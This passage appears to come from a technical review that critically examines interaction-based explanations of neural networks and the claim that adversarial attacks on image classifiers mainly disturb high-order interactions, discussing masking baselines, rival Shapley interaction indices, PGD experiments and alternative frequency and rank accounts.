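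One reason may be that the average over contexts of a given size is easier to estimate by sampling than the Harsanyi interactions of all subsets. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), from the same group, calculated the Harsanyi interaction of every subset for networks trained on two tables of data with 12 and 10 variables. Nearly all the interactions were close to zero, so a few sets of variables accounted for most of what the networks did. Those calculations required at most 4,096 subsets, but an image of 256 cells has $2^{256}$, too many to go through.

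The group also uses "order" in another sense. In *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the order of an interaction is the number of variables in the interacting set. In the paper's example, the words "laws", "of" and "motion" jointly raise a language model's score for "acceleration" by 0.41, which is an interaction of order 3. A finding that interactions of low order in this sense are more reliable applies to small sets of interacting variables, and does not carry over to interactions in small contexts.

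### The masking curve

Studies often report one number per order, the average of $I^{(m)}(i,j)$ over all pairs. That average turns out to be much simpler than its definition suggests. Let $V(k)$ be the average output when $k$ randomly chosen variables are visible and the rest are masked. Plotted against $k$, this is the masking curve. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\bigl[I^{(m)}(i,j)\bigr] = V(m+2) - 2V(m+1) + V(m)$$

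This follows from averaging $\Delta v$ over a random pair and a random context of $m$ other variables. The pair and its context together are a random set of $m+2$ variables, so the first term averages to $V(m+2)$. The context plus one member of the pair is a random set of $m+1$ variables, so the two subtracted terms each average to $V(m+1)$. The remaining term, for the context alone, averages to $V(m)$.

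In the three-player game, $V(0)$ and $V(1)$ are 0, $V(2)$ is 1/3 because one of the three pairs has value 1, and $V(3)$ is 3. The formula gives 1/3 − 0 + 0 = 1/3 at order 0 and 3 − 2/3 + 0 = 7/3 at order 1. Both match the averages in the first table.

The identity also follows from a result that Ren and colleagues prove in their appendix: when the context grows from $m$ to $m+1$ variables, a variable's average contribution grows by its average interaction of order $m$. Averaged over all variables, the contribution in a context of $m$ is $V(m+1) - V(m)$, the slope of the masking curve. The average interaction of order $m$ is therefore the change in that slope, which is the curve's curvature.

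The signed average at order $m$ is therefore the curvature of the masking curve at that point. It is positive where each additional cell adds more than the last, and negative where each adds less. It does not show which variables interact. Two networks that rely on entirely different parts of an image, but lose accuracy at the same rate as more of it is masked, could have the same average interaction at every order. When applied to averages, the rule for splitting the output by order only reconstructs the end of the curve from its starting value, initial slope and curvature. Ren and colleagues' main evidence about attacks uses this signed average, so it is evidence about how attacks change the curvature of the masking curve.

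Unlike the signed average, the average absolute value of the interactions cannot be computed from the masking curve, and it can be nonzero when the curve is flat. For example, a game with three players might have $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$, $v(\{1,3\}) = -1$, and $v = 0$ for every other subset. The masking curve is then zero everywhere, and the signed average is zero at both orders. But at each order, the interaction is 1 between players 1 and 2, −1 between players 1 and 3, and 0 between players 2 and 3, so the average absolute value is 2/3.

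Deng and colleagues use absolute values to compare the strength of interactions of different orders within a network. In convolutional networks, vision transformers, language models and networks for tables and 3D shapes, they found a U-shaped profile, with strong interactions at orders below about $0.1n$ and above about $0.9n$ and weak ones in the middle. They take the absolute value only after averaging over contexts, so positive and negative interactions can still cancel. For example, a pair that interacts with strength +1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the other half counts as zero. Each pair has only one context at order 0 and at the highest order, so nothing can cancel there. The middle orders may therefore appear weak because interactions vary from one context to another, rather than because they are small in each.

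### Choices that change the numbers

Each of these quantities depends on the network, the image and how the analyst turns them into a game. The most obvious of the analyst's choices is the baseline for masked variables. Suppose that in the three-player game a different baseline for player 2 leaves some evidence visible, so that $v(\{1,3\})$ rises from 0 to 1. The network and the image are the same, and the output for the whole image is still 3, but the average interaction doubles from 1/3 to 2/3 at order 0 and falls from 7/3 to 5/3 at order 1.

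Ren and colleagues repeated their measurement on one network, a ResNet-18, with masked variables set to zero instead of the average, and still found that attacks mainly affected high orders. This is reassuring, but the test may not be very demanding. Software usually shifts an image's colours so that their average is close to zero before passing it to the network. If Ren and colleagues set the variables to zero after that step, zero and the average were nearly the same baseline. A blurred copy of the image, or cells from other photographs, would differ more from the average. The group has treated the choice of baseline as an open problem in other work, on learning good baseline values for Shapley values.

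The masking curve shows why the baseline matters more at some orders than at others. An interaction of order 26 depends on images with about 26 to 28 of their 256 cells visible. These heavily masked images resemble little in the training data, whereas an interaction of order 243 depends on almost complete images. Comparing low and high orders therefore also means comparing strange inputs with nearly ordinary photographs.

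*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* takes strong interactions between a few scattered patches as a sign that networks extract information that people would not recognise. But the network may instead be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image, most of which is masked. Measuring interactions with masks can't distinguish the two explanations, because the output would change when a patch appears in either case. An analyst would have to train or test the network on masked images to tell them apart.

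The size of the cells also affects what counts as an interaction. On an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a 16 by 16 grid has cells of 14 by 14 pixels. Any effect among the 196 pixels of one cell, such as an edge or a small texture, counts as the contribution of a single variable and not as an interaction. In the three-player game, if players 1 and 2 are neighbouring patches and the analyst merges them, the new player has a value of 1 on its own, and its interaction with player 3 is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, at order 0. Merging has turned the pair effect into an individual contribution and the three-player effect into an interaction of the lowest order.

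An interaction between "few variables" on this grid can therefore involve hundreds of pixels. As the example shows, making the grid finer or coarser can also change the order of the same effect, or stop it from counting as an interaction. Researchers usually give the order as a fraction of $n$, such as $0.95n$, but orders given this way may not be comparable across grids of different sizes.

The choice of output can create or remove interactions. Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability of the correct category, while the 2021 paper on the bottleneck and its 2025 successor use the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose a classifier with two categories has log-odds of 0 with neither of two patches present, 2 with either one and 4 with both. Each patch adds 2 whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero. The corresponding log probabilities are −0.69, −0.13 and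 −0.02, which give an interaction of about −0.46.

Here the log probability produces a negative interaction because it can never exceed zero. Once the network is confident, its log probability can rise only slightly as more of the image appears, so the masking curve flattens even if the evidence keeps accumulating at the same rate. This affects high orders most, since they depend on nearly complete images. Both outputs are valid choices, but interactions from papers that use different outputs are not directly comparable.

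The last source of uncertainty is sampling. With 256 cells there are 32,640 pairs, and at the middle order each pair has about $10^{75}$ possible contexts. Ren and colleagues drew 200 pairs at random for each image, and 100 contexts for each pair and order. Each interaction requires four outputs, so a single order can take 80,000 runs of the network per image. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* used the same numbers of pairs and contexts but drew only pairs of cells no more than two apart, on the grounds that neighbours usually interact more strongly. The average over such pairs may differ from the curvature of the masking curve, which depends on all pairs.

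When that paper repeated its sampling, its estimates of interaction strength differed by less than 5% on average with new contexts and by less than 10% with new pairs. The estimates are therefore stable, but they could still be too high, because random errors in the pairs' interactions don't cancel once absolute values are taken, and every repetition has the same upward bias. Signed averages avoid this bias, but they can be much closer to zero, where an error of the same size is larger relative to the average.

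### Criticism and rival indices

Four conditions uniquely determine the Shapley value, but many interaction indices satisfy the natural counterparts of those conditions. Researchers have proposed several, each with an additional condition that makes it unique, and have criticised one another's choices.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, objected that the Shapley interaction index does not divide up the total output. They found that this can exaggerate interactions or give them what seems to be the wrong sign. In the three-player game, the three Shapley values add up to 3, which is the total output, and the pair interactions add another 4.

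Their alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, limits the explanation to sets of at most $k$ players. For $k=2$, each player first receives the value it has alone. The players then line up in random order, and each pair receives its interaction in the context of the players ahead of both. Averaging over all orders gives 5/3 to the pair of players 1 and 2 and 2/3 to each of the other pairs, for a total of 3.

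Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, criticised this index for assigning every effect of more than $k$ players to the sets of exactly $k$ and none to smaller ones, which in their view distorts both. *SHAP-IQ* (2023), a method for estimating all these indices, likewise notes that the condition favours the largest sets. *Faith-Shap* instead chooses the individual and pair terms that best approximate the value of every subset, while matching the values of the full and empty sets exactly.

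| Index | Players 1 and 2 | Each other pair | Individual players | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 1 | 7/6, 7/6 and 2/3 | 7 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 5/3 | 2/3 | 0 each | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | 1 | −1/3 each | 3 |

The Faith-Shap terms for players 1 and 2 sum to 2 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 4/3, while the pair's true value is 1. The Shapley-Taylor terms sum to 5/3. Over all subsets, Faith-Shap's total squared error is half that of Shapley-Taylor. But Faith-Shap gives each player a negative individual score, even though no player alone lowers the output. Individual and pair terms cannot represent a three-player effect without some such distortion.

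Requiring the terms to add up to the total does not single out one interaction index. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that the Shapley-Taylor index still divides the total exactly if some orderings of the players are more likely than others, so there is one such index for every choice of probabilities.

The complaint about totals does not apply to the rule Ren and colleagues use to split the output in their work on adversarial examples. Like the Shapley-Taylor index, the rule starts from the value each player has alone, and its weights match those that come from lining up the players at random. Summing a pair's terms in the rule over all orders gives the pair's Shapley-Taylor index.

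For pairs, all three indices are weighted averages of the same multi-order interactions. The Shapley interaction index gives every order the same weight, $\frac{1}{n-1}$. Shapley-Taylor gives order $m$ the weight $\frac{2(n-1-m)}{n(n-1)}$, which is largest for small contexts, and Faith-Shap gives it $\frac{6(m+1)(n-1-m)}{(n+1)n(n-1)}$, which is largest for medium ones. With 256 cells, orders of 230 and above receive 9.8% of the weight in the Shapley interaction index, 1.0% in Shapley-Taylor and 2.8% in Faith-Shap. A change confined to these orders would barely change the latter two indices.

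This is a good argument for reporting every order separately, since readers can then apply whichever weights they prefer. Deng and colleagues offer a different defence, arguing that the multi-order interaction is well founded because it satisfies five conditions, including linearity, symmetry and a rule for recovering the output, and because it has exact links to the established indices. But the purified version from 2020 satisfies counterparts of the same conditions, so the conditions are no reason to prefer the mixed version. They also don't show whether high orders reflect large patterns.

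Integrated Hessians, a method that Joseph Janizek and colleagues published in 2021, moves the whole input gradually from a baseline to its true value instead of masking individual cells. Along the way it adds up the second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one variable changes with another. It still needs a baseline, as well as a smooth network. Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the method has to replace the kinks with smooth curves first. All the variables move together, so there is no set of visible variables to count and the method has no equivalent of order.

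## The claim that attacks mainly disturb high-order interactions

The best-known result of the cooperative account comes from Ren and colleagues, who measured the average interaction at each order in ordinary photographs before and after attacking them. Interactions in nearly complete images changed most. Ren and colleagues concluded that attacks work by disturbing complex patterns that involve most of an image, and that simple patterns are naturally robust. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the work in 2021 and lists it under another title, *Towards a Unified Game-Theoretic View of Adversarial Perturbations and Robustness*.

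### The experiment

Ren and colleagues tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet50-4, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16. They also tested an ordinary PointNet++, a network that recognises three-dimensional objects from sets of points, on ModelNet10, a collection of objects in ten classes.

They attacked with PGD, using steps of 2/255 and a bound of 32/255, eight times the bound on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard. To compare networks fairly, they controlled each perturbation so it did about the same damage. In an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong answer, the raw score of the correct category had to fall by about 8. In a targeted attack, the score of a chosen wrong category had to rise by about 8 relative to the correct one. An ordinary network loses 8 points to a much smaller perturbation than a robust one does, so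 the size of the perturbations differed between networks.

They then computed the average interaction at orders from $0.1n$ to $0.95n$ in the clean and attacked images, using the log probability of the correct category as the output. Masking a cell of an attacked image replaces the whole cell, including its part of the perturbation, with the average.

In the ordinary ResNet-18, the untargeted attack lowered the average interaction at order $0.95n$ from 0.01 to −0.059. Orders below $0.5n$ fell only slightly. When Ren and colleagues added up the absolute changes at the eleven orders they measured, order $0.95n$ accounted for 38% of the total, order $0.9n$ for 22%, and the five orders from $0.1n$ to $0.5n$ together for 5%. High orders also changed most in the other ordinary networks, including PointNet++, and in a ResNet-50 trained for randomised smoothing.

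High-order interactions rose markedly, rather than falling, when the output was the log probability of the wrong category that the attacked network chose. They usually also rose when the output combined the scores of all categories except the correct one. An attack therefore removes support for the right answer and builds support for a wrong one, and both effects are largest when nearly the whole image is visible.

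A further test varied the strength of the attack on the ordinary ResNet-18. As the number of PGD steps increased from 4 to 32, the change grew from 0.23 to 0.61 at order $0.95n$ and from 0.05 to 0.15 at order $0.7n$. The changes at order $0.95n$ are much larger than the 0.069 of the main experiment, presumably because the attacks did not stop at a fixed level of damage. The ratio between the two orders stayed close to four, so stronger attacks seem to produce more of the same effect.

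### From large contexts to fragile patterns

The conclusion about complex patterns takes several steps:

1. A network's output is the sum of interactions of different orders, suitably weighted, plus what each cell contributes alone.
2. The damage from an attack is therefore the sum of the changes in these terms.
3. The attack changes the average interaction most at high orders.
4. High-order interactions represent complex patterns that extend over much of the image.
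5. Complex patterns are therefore the fragile part of what a network has learned.

The decomposition of the output is a theorem, and the decomposition of the damage follows from it. Ren and colleagues then drop the contributions of single cells because each is usually small. But there are 256 cells, so if the attack changed the log probability by only 0.01 with each cell visible on its own, the dropped terms would add up to 2.56. Leaving them out makes the decomposition inexact, though this is probably not a serious problem for the argument.

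The inference from high orders to image-wide patterns is much weaker, because a large context also contains small patterns. The highest order in the experiment is even poorly suited to detecting very large patterns. At order $0.95n$, the masks hide eleven of the 254 cells outside the pair, and a pattern contributes only if it includes none of those eleven. A pattern that covers half the image contributes in about 0.04% of contexts, and a pattern of 200 cells in about one context in 40 million. Patterns that span most of the image would have to be enormously strong or numerous to cause the change that Ren and colleagues measured.

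The rate at which the change grows with order gives a rough estimate of the size of the patterns involved. In the ordinary ResNet-18, the change was about five times as large at order $0.8n$ as at order $0.5n$, which is roughly the growth expected if it were confined to patterns of five or six cells. Between orders $0.9n$ and $0.95n$ it grew by a factor of 1.75, which corresponds to patterns of about twelve cells. These sizes are averages over a mixture of patterns, and effects of opposite sign may cancel. Still, twelve cells are about 5% of the image. A pattern of that size is not trivial, and its cells could be scattered across the image, but it is far smaller than the "collaborations among most pixels in the image" that Ren and colleagues describe.

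### The mutual-information proposition

Ren and colleagues say that they also partly prove their claim. The proof concerns a different value function, the entropy $H(Y\mid X_S)$, which measures how uncertain the network's answer $Y$ is, on average over images, when only the cells in $S$ are visible. If $v(S) = H(Y\mid X_S)$, then

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|S|=m}\bigl[MI(X_i;X_j;Y\mid X_S)\bigr]$$

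The quantity on the right is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much of the information cell $i$ gives about the answer is also available from cell $j$, once the cells in $S$ are visible. It is negative when the two cells give more information together than separately.

The equality is correct and can be proved in a few lines. Making cell $i$ visible reduces the entropy by some amount, and the interaction is that reduction when cell $j$ is hidden minus the reduction when it is visible. The printed proof contains two sign errors, but they cancel. However, a network's outputs for masked images need not be consistent with one another as conditional probabilities must be, and when they aren't, the right-hand side is not a true mutual information. For example, the network might become less certain on average as more of the image appears, which is impossible for true conditional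 entropies.

Entropy is also a poor substitute for the log probability of the correct category, because it does not depend on which category is correct. In the panda example, the network went from moderate confidence in "panda" to near certainty about "gibbon". The log probability of "panda" fell sharply, and the entropy also fell, as it would have if the network had become almost certain of "panda". Ren and colleagues argue that entropy tends to fall when the log probability rises, but their argument is for correct predictions, and a successful attack makes the prediction wrong.

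Even for entropy, the equality doesn't establish that high orders are more sensitive. Ren and colleagues argue informally that attacks disturb high-order interactions more because their contexts are larger and so contain more perturbed cells. No theorem bounds how much the mutual information changes when the cells in $S$ are perturbed. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much of the perturbation is visible, not on how complex the patterns are. About a tenth of the perturbation is visible at order 26, compared with almost all of it at order 243.

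### An attack made for the whole image

That difference suggests another explanation of the experiment. PGD adjusts each pixel according to its effect on the complete image, with all the other adjustments in place. The measurement then masks some of the cells, which makes the image less like the one PGD made the perturbation for. The damage should therefore be greatest on the complete image and fade quickly as the measurement masks more cells, whatever kind of feature the attack exploits.

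The signed average interaction is the curvature of the masking curve, so damage that appears mostly at the end of the curve shows up as a change in the highest-order interactions. Suppose a network gives the correct category the following average log probabilities. The numbers are invented and exaggerate the effect to make it easy to see.

| Image | $n-2$ cells visible | $n-1$ cells visible | All $n$ cells visible | Average interaction at order $n-2$ |
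|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Attacked | −1.5 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

For the clean image, the last column is −0.10 − 2(−0.20) − 0.30 = 0. For the attacked image, it is −4.0 − 2(−2.0) − 1.5 = −1.5. The attack has greatly changed the highest-order interaction, because the last cell to appear does four times as much harm as the one before. But what the attack damaged cannot be identified from these numbers, since a perturbation that imitates fur texture in many small places could produce this curve, and so could one that distorts the outline of the whole animal.

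The rise for the wrong category has the same explanation. If the perturbation works best on the complete image, the wrong category gains most as the last cells appear, and its masking curve bends upwards at the end. The rise is therefore not separate evidence that complex patterns are fragile. The change at high orders also grows with the number of PGD steps, as expected, since a stronger attack widens the gap at the end of the curve.

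The experiment is still informative despite this objection. If every perturbed cell lowered the output by the same amount regardless of which other cells were visible, as in the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues, the gap between the clean and attacked curves would grow in a straight line and no average interaction would change. The average interactions did change in the experiment, so the damage to deep networks is not proportional to the visible share of the perturbation. Part of the departure from a straight line may come from the logarithm, because the log probability of the correct category barely changes until the score of a wrong category gets close to that of the correct one. Repeating the measurement with raw scores would remove that part.

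Ren and colleagues could reply that needing a nearly complete image is exactly what they mean by high order, so the objection only restates their finding. That would be a fair defence of the finding, but it would mean giving up their more interesting claim about complex patterns.

They could also reply that the method does not always give the same result. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18, order $0.95n$ accounted for only 16% of the total change, against 38% in the ordinary one, and the five orders up to $0.5n$ accounted for 27% instead of 5%. Both networks faced an attack made for the whole image and then the same masks. Ordinary networks also have low-order interactions to disturb, since Deng and colleagues found strong ones in clean images. So the whole-image objection can't explain the entire profile unless the networks differ in some further way.

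The size of the perturbations could explain that difference. Only larger perturbations fool robust networks, and these may be coherent enough to keep working when part of the image is missing. The profile would then describe how well a perturbation survives masking. It would remain unclear whether the profile also describes the complexity of the features that the perturbation damages.

An attack optimised to survive masking would help to decide. Instead of maximising the loss on the complete image, the attacker would maximise its average over many random masks:

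$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[L(\theta,\,(x+\delta)_S,\,y)\bigr]$$

Here $(x+\delta)_S$ is the attacked image with every cell outside $S$ masked, and the researcher would vary the size of $S$. If simple patterns are naturally robust, this attack should either still change mainly the high orders or do much less damage for the same bound. If it does as much damage but the largest changes move to lower orders, the original profile came mostly from how PGD made the perturbation.

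A second test would use a network that combines pixels only within small regions and then adds up the evidence from each region, so its raw scores contain no image-wide patterns. If an attack still changed mainly the high-order interactions of those scores, image-wide patterns could not be the cause. Ren and colleagues ran neither test. They found that masking part of an adversarial example often restores the correct answer, but both explanations predict this.

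### Counting the effect on the output

The results so far concern the size of the interactions. To find out how much of the damage comes through each order, Ren and colleagues multiply the change at each order by its weight in the output. They call the result the attacking utility:

$$\Delta J^{(m)} = \frac{n-1-m}{n(n-1)}\,\Delta I^{(m)}$$

Here $\Delta I^{(m)}$ is the average interaction of order $m$ in clean images minus the average in attacked ones. With 256 cells, the weight at order $0.95n$ is about one eleventh of that at $0.5n$. In the ordinary ResNet-18, the change was 18 times as large at order $0.95n$ as at $0.5n$, but because of the smaller weight, the utility was only about 1.7 times as large.

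The next table applies these weights to the changes Ren and colleagues report for both versions of ResNet-18. The calculation interpolates linearly between the eleven measured orders and assumes that all the changes have the same sign.

| Orders | Ordinary network, change in interactions | Ordinary network, utility | Adversarially trained, change in interactions | Adversarially trained, utility |
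|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1n$ to $0.5n$ | 8% | 23% | 30% | 52% |
| $0.5n$ to $0.8n$ | 33% | 48% | 42% | 39% |
| $0.8n$ to $0.95n$ | 59% | 29% | 28% | 9% |

By this count, an attack on the ordinary network changes high-order interactions most but does more of its damage through orders between $0.5n$ and $0.8n$. In the adversarially trained network, more than half of the damage comes through orders below $0.5n$. Ren and colleagues also observe that low and middle orders have more utility in adversarially trained networks, and base their explanation of adversarial training on this.

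But these weights belong to the rule that adds cells to a fully masked image. Under the equally exact rule that removes cells from the whole image, the highest band's share in the ordinary network is 67% instead of 29%. Any claim that an attack does most of its damage through high orders, or through middle ones, therefore depends on which rule is used. The raw changes in interactions don't depend on that choice, so they are safer evidence.

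Some utilities are negative, most clearly in DenseNet-161, which means that the attack raised the average interaction at those orders. Ren and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which a large loss at high orders can push low-order interactions up, because the utilities must add up to the total damage. But this constraint is arithmetic and not a mechanism inside the network, and it is equally consistent with a loss at low orders pushing high-order interactions up.

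The same sum can be used to check the measurements, and the published numbers for the ordinary ResNet-18 seem to fail this check. The change of 0.069 at order $0.95n$ is 38.3% of the total over the eleven orders, which fixes the combined size of the other ten changes. With the missing orders filled in and the weights applied, the utilities between $0.1n$ and $0.95n$ add up to a fall of about 125 in the log probability of the correct category. Yet the attack lowered that category's raw score by only about 8, so the score of some wrong category would have had to rise by more than 100 points, which is implausible for a network of this kind. The dropped single-cell terms are unlikely to close the gap, because a perturbed cell shown alone would have to give the correct category a log probability about 0.4 higher than the clean cell does.

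One possible explanation is that the sampled pairs were not typical. Ren and colleagues describe them as random, but if they were neighbouring cells, like the pairs in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, their average interaction could exceed the curvature of the masking curve. The comparison between orders could then still be sound, but the utilities could not be parts of the actual damage. The whole-image objection would still apply, since the interaction of any pair at order 243 depends only on images with 243 to 245 cells visible.

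### Repetitions

Few other researchers have repeated the analysis. Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Adversarial attacks in deep neural networks*, applied it to re-identification models, which match pictures of the same person or object across different cameras. They too concluded that attacks mainly target high-order interactions, and they discussed possible reasons for minor variations in their results. This extends the finding to another task and makes it less likely to be peculiar to ImageNet classifiers. The result doesn't help to choose between the explanations, because both predict the same measurement.

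Deng and colleagues, also in Zhang's group, trained networks to rely mainly on interactions of low, middle or high order, and found that the low-order networks withstood attacks best and the high-order networks worst. The study uses the same measure and has the same senior author as the original, so it is not an independent replication. But it varies the network instead of comparing images before and after an attack, so the bend at the end of one masking curve cannot by itself explain the result. Its weakness is that training a network to favour one order may also change other properties that affect its robustness.

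## Which features are fragile, and whether complexity is what makes them so

Ren and colleagues argue that the fragile part of what a network learns is the interactions between inputs in large contexts. Other researchers had already proposed explanations of fragility that involve neither interactions nor complexity, and the different explanations can conflict for the same perturbation.

### The candidates

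Andrew Ilyas and colleagues made fragility part of the definition in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). For them, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is predictive if $y f(x)$ is positive on average, and non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative:

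$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Bigr] < 0$$

Balcan and colleagues' feature with an average of 0.01 meets both conditions when the attacker can shift it by 0.02, because the attack lowers its average to −0.01.

To show that such features exist in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. An image of a dog that the network now classified as a cat, for example, was labelled a cat. To a person, nearly all the new labels were wrong. A new network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images far better than chance, so the perturbations contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

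Another account places the weakness in high frequencies, meaning fine detail. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves. If $F^{(h,w)}$ is the strength of the wave with $h$ cycles down the image and $w$ across it, the image's content at frequency $r$ is

$$F^{(r)} = \sqrt{\sum_{h^2+w^2=r^2} \bigl|F^{(h,w)}\bigr|^2}$$

The rank account uses a different decomposition. The singular value decomposition writes a grid of pixel values $X$ as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column of numbers $u_k$ and one row $v_k^\top$, with the strongest first:

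$$X = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots$$

The rank of an image is the number of patterns needed to build it, and the high-rank components are the weakest of these patterns. According to Ren and colleagues, Malhar Jere and colleagues found in 2020 that ordinary networks rely somewhat on these components and that adversarially trained networks rely more on the low-rank ones.

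The interaction account has two versions. One concerns pairs of variables in large contexts, the other Harsanyi interactions of large sets.

| Candidate | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| High-order interaction | How a pair of variables affects the output when most others are visible | Network, input, masking |
| Harsanyi interaction of a large set | An effect that disappears if any member is masked | Network, input, masking |
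| Predictive non-robust feature | A number that predicts the label until someone attacks it | Data, labels, ε |
| High-frequency component | Fine detail | The image alone |
| High-rank component | What remains after the strongest row-and-column patterns | The image alone |

A perturbation can have high frequency but low rank. For example, one that brightens every second column of pixels and darkens the rest has the highest possible horizontal frequency, but its rank is one because every row is the same. However, a perturbation made only of very low frequencies must also have low rank, because an image whose waves complete at most $r$ cycles in each direction has rank at most $2r+1$.

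Whether a perturbation is striped or has high rank does not determine whether interactions between pixels are involved. A linear classifier has no such interactions, and the best attack on it moves each pixel according to the sign of its weight. That attack is striped if the signs alternate from column to column, and has high rank if they are scattered at random.

### Comparisons with frequency and rank

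Ren and colleagues argue that interactions, more than frequency or rank, capture the essential property of what attacks disturb. To compare interactions with frequency, they measured how well each separates clean images from attacked ones, using Fisher's discriminant ratio, which divides the variance between the two groups by the variance within them. High-order interactions scored higher than frequencies.

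This is a test of detection, and it favours interactions for reasons that have little to do with explanation. The interactions are computed from the log probability of the correct category, which the attack is designed to lower. That log probability alone, computed for the whole image, would also separate the groups very well. The frequency measure uses neither the network's answer nor the correct label.

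The ratio is also lower for quantities that vary a lot between photographs. Suppose an attack adds 2 units of high-frequency content to every photograph, while photographs differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10. The variance between the original and attacked groups is then 1 and the variance within them is 100, which gives a ratio of 0.01, although the attack raised the high-frequency content of every image. Comparing each photograph with its attacked copy would reveal the change. A better test of the frequency account would be to remove one band of frequencies at a time from the perturbation and check whether the attack still works.

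Ren and colleagues reduced the rank of clean and attacked images to a quarter of full rank, and then to a sixteenth. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this keeps at most 56 patterns and then 14. The first reduction raised the high-order interactions of attacked images much more than those of clean ones, partly reversing the attack's effect. The second changed interactions of all orders, and its effects on clean and attacked images were similar at low orders but very different at high orders.

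They conclude that high-order interactions distinguish attacked images better than rank reduction does. But the first result is good evidence for the rank account, as they partly acknowledge in writing that perturbations were mainly high-rank components. Reducing the rank changes the image, and the interactions measure how the network responds. Even if interactions distinguish attacked images more clearly, that doesn't rule out rank as the explanation. The perturbation could consist mostly of high-rank components and, for that reason, disturb the network's output most when nearly the whole image is visible.

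### Large patterns and random noise

Zhang's group later moved from studying large contexts to studying large patterns. In *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts*, Qihan Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023) studied networks in which each weight is a Gaussian distribution instead of a fixed number. (The 2021 study was led by a different researcher, Jie Ren.) To classify an input, a Bayesian network draws several sets of weights and averages the resulting probabilities. Qihan Ren and colleagues argue that Harsanyi interactions of large sets are more sensitive to noise, that noise makes them harder to learn, and that a network with noisy weights therefore learns fewer of them.

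Noisy weights are difficult to analyse, so Qihan Ren and colleagues replaced them with noise in the input and early layers of an ordinary network. This network's internal features closely matched those of the network with noisy weights, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.06 to 0.16 on four tests, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a crude Gaussian approximation.

The central theorem concerns a set of $k$ variables whose joint effect on the original input is $U$. Each variable lies at a distance $\tau$ from its masked value and receives independent noise $\epsilon_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. Keeping only the simplest term of a Taylor expansion, the interaction becomes $U\prod_i(1+\epsilon_i/\tau)$. Its mean is $U$, and its variance is

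$$U^2\left[\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{k}-1\right]$$

The variance grows exponentially with $k$, so large interactions are "much more sensitive", according to the study. The researchers tested this by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and two tabular datasets, and found that the variance of the interactions rose exponentially with the size of the set. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports a similar theorem and the same roughly exponential rise.

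The formula is exponential, but the variance grows slowly over the range of these experiments. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of $\tau$, the variance is 0.01 $U^2$ for one variable and 0.105 $U^2$ for ten, which is almost proportional to the size of the set. The proof also ignores noise larger than $\tau$ as extremely unlikely, which is reasonable only if $\sigma$ is at most about a third of $\tau$. Even at a third, the variance for ten variables is only 17 times the variance for one.

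A more general theorem in the study covers the other terms of the expansion, but its guarantee is even weaker. It shows that when variables are added to a set, the variance of the larger set is at least that of the original multiplied by one factor for each added variable. For the simplest term, every factor equals 1, so the theorem shows only that the larger set has the larger variance. If the measured growth really was steep, something besides this mechanism probably contributed to it.

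### What independent errors would do

The definition of a Harsanyi interaction suggests what that might be. To isolate the joint effect of $k$ variables, an analyst adds and subtracts the outputs for all $2^k$ ways of masking them. If each output carries an independent error of variance $s^2$, the signs don't matter and the variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}\,[U(T)] = \sum_{L\subseteq T}\mathrm{Var}\,[v(L)] = 2^{|T|}\,s^2$$

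| Variables in the set | Variance in the theorem, relative to one variable ($\sigma=\tau/10$) | Variance from independent errors, relative to one output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 32 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 1,024 |

Even in a model with no interactions, small independent errors in the outputs would therefore make the measured interactions fluctuate, and the fluctuations would grow exponentially with the number of variables involved. With errors of 0.01, the measured interaction of two variables would fluctuate around its true value of zero by about 0.02, and that of ten variables by about 0.32. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023), another paper from Zhang's group, derives the same sum and concludes that interactions enlarge unavoidable noise in the output.

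Real errors are not fully independent, because the masked copies of an image share most of their pixels. An error that shifts every output equally cancels. The factor of $2^k$ is therefore a benchmark, not a prediction. If the variance roughly doubles with each added variable, the arithmetic of the measure could explain it. Only a clear departure from that rate would be evidence about the patterns themselves.

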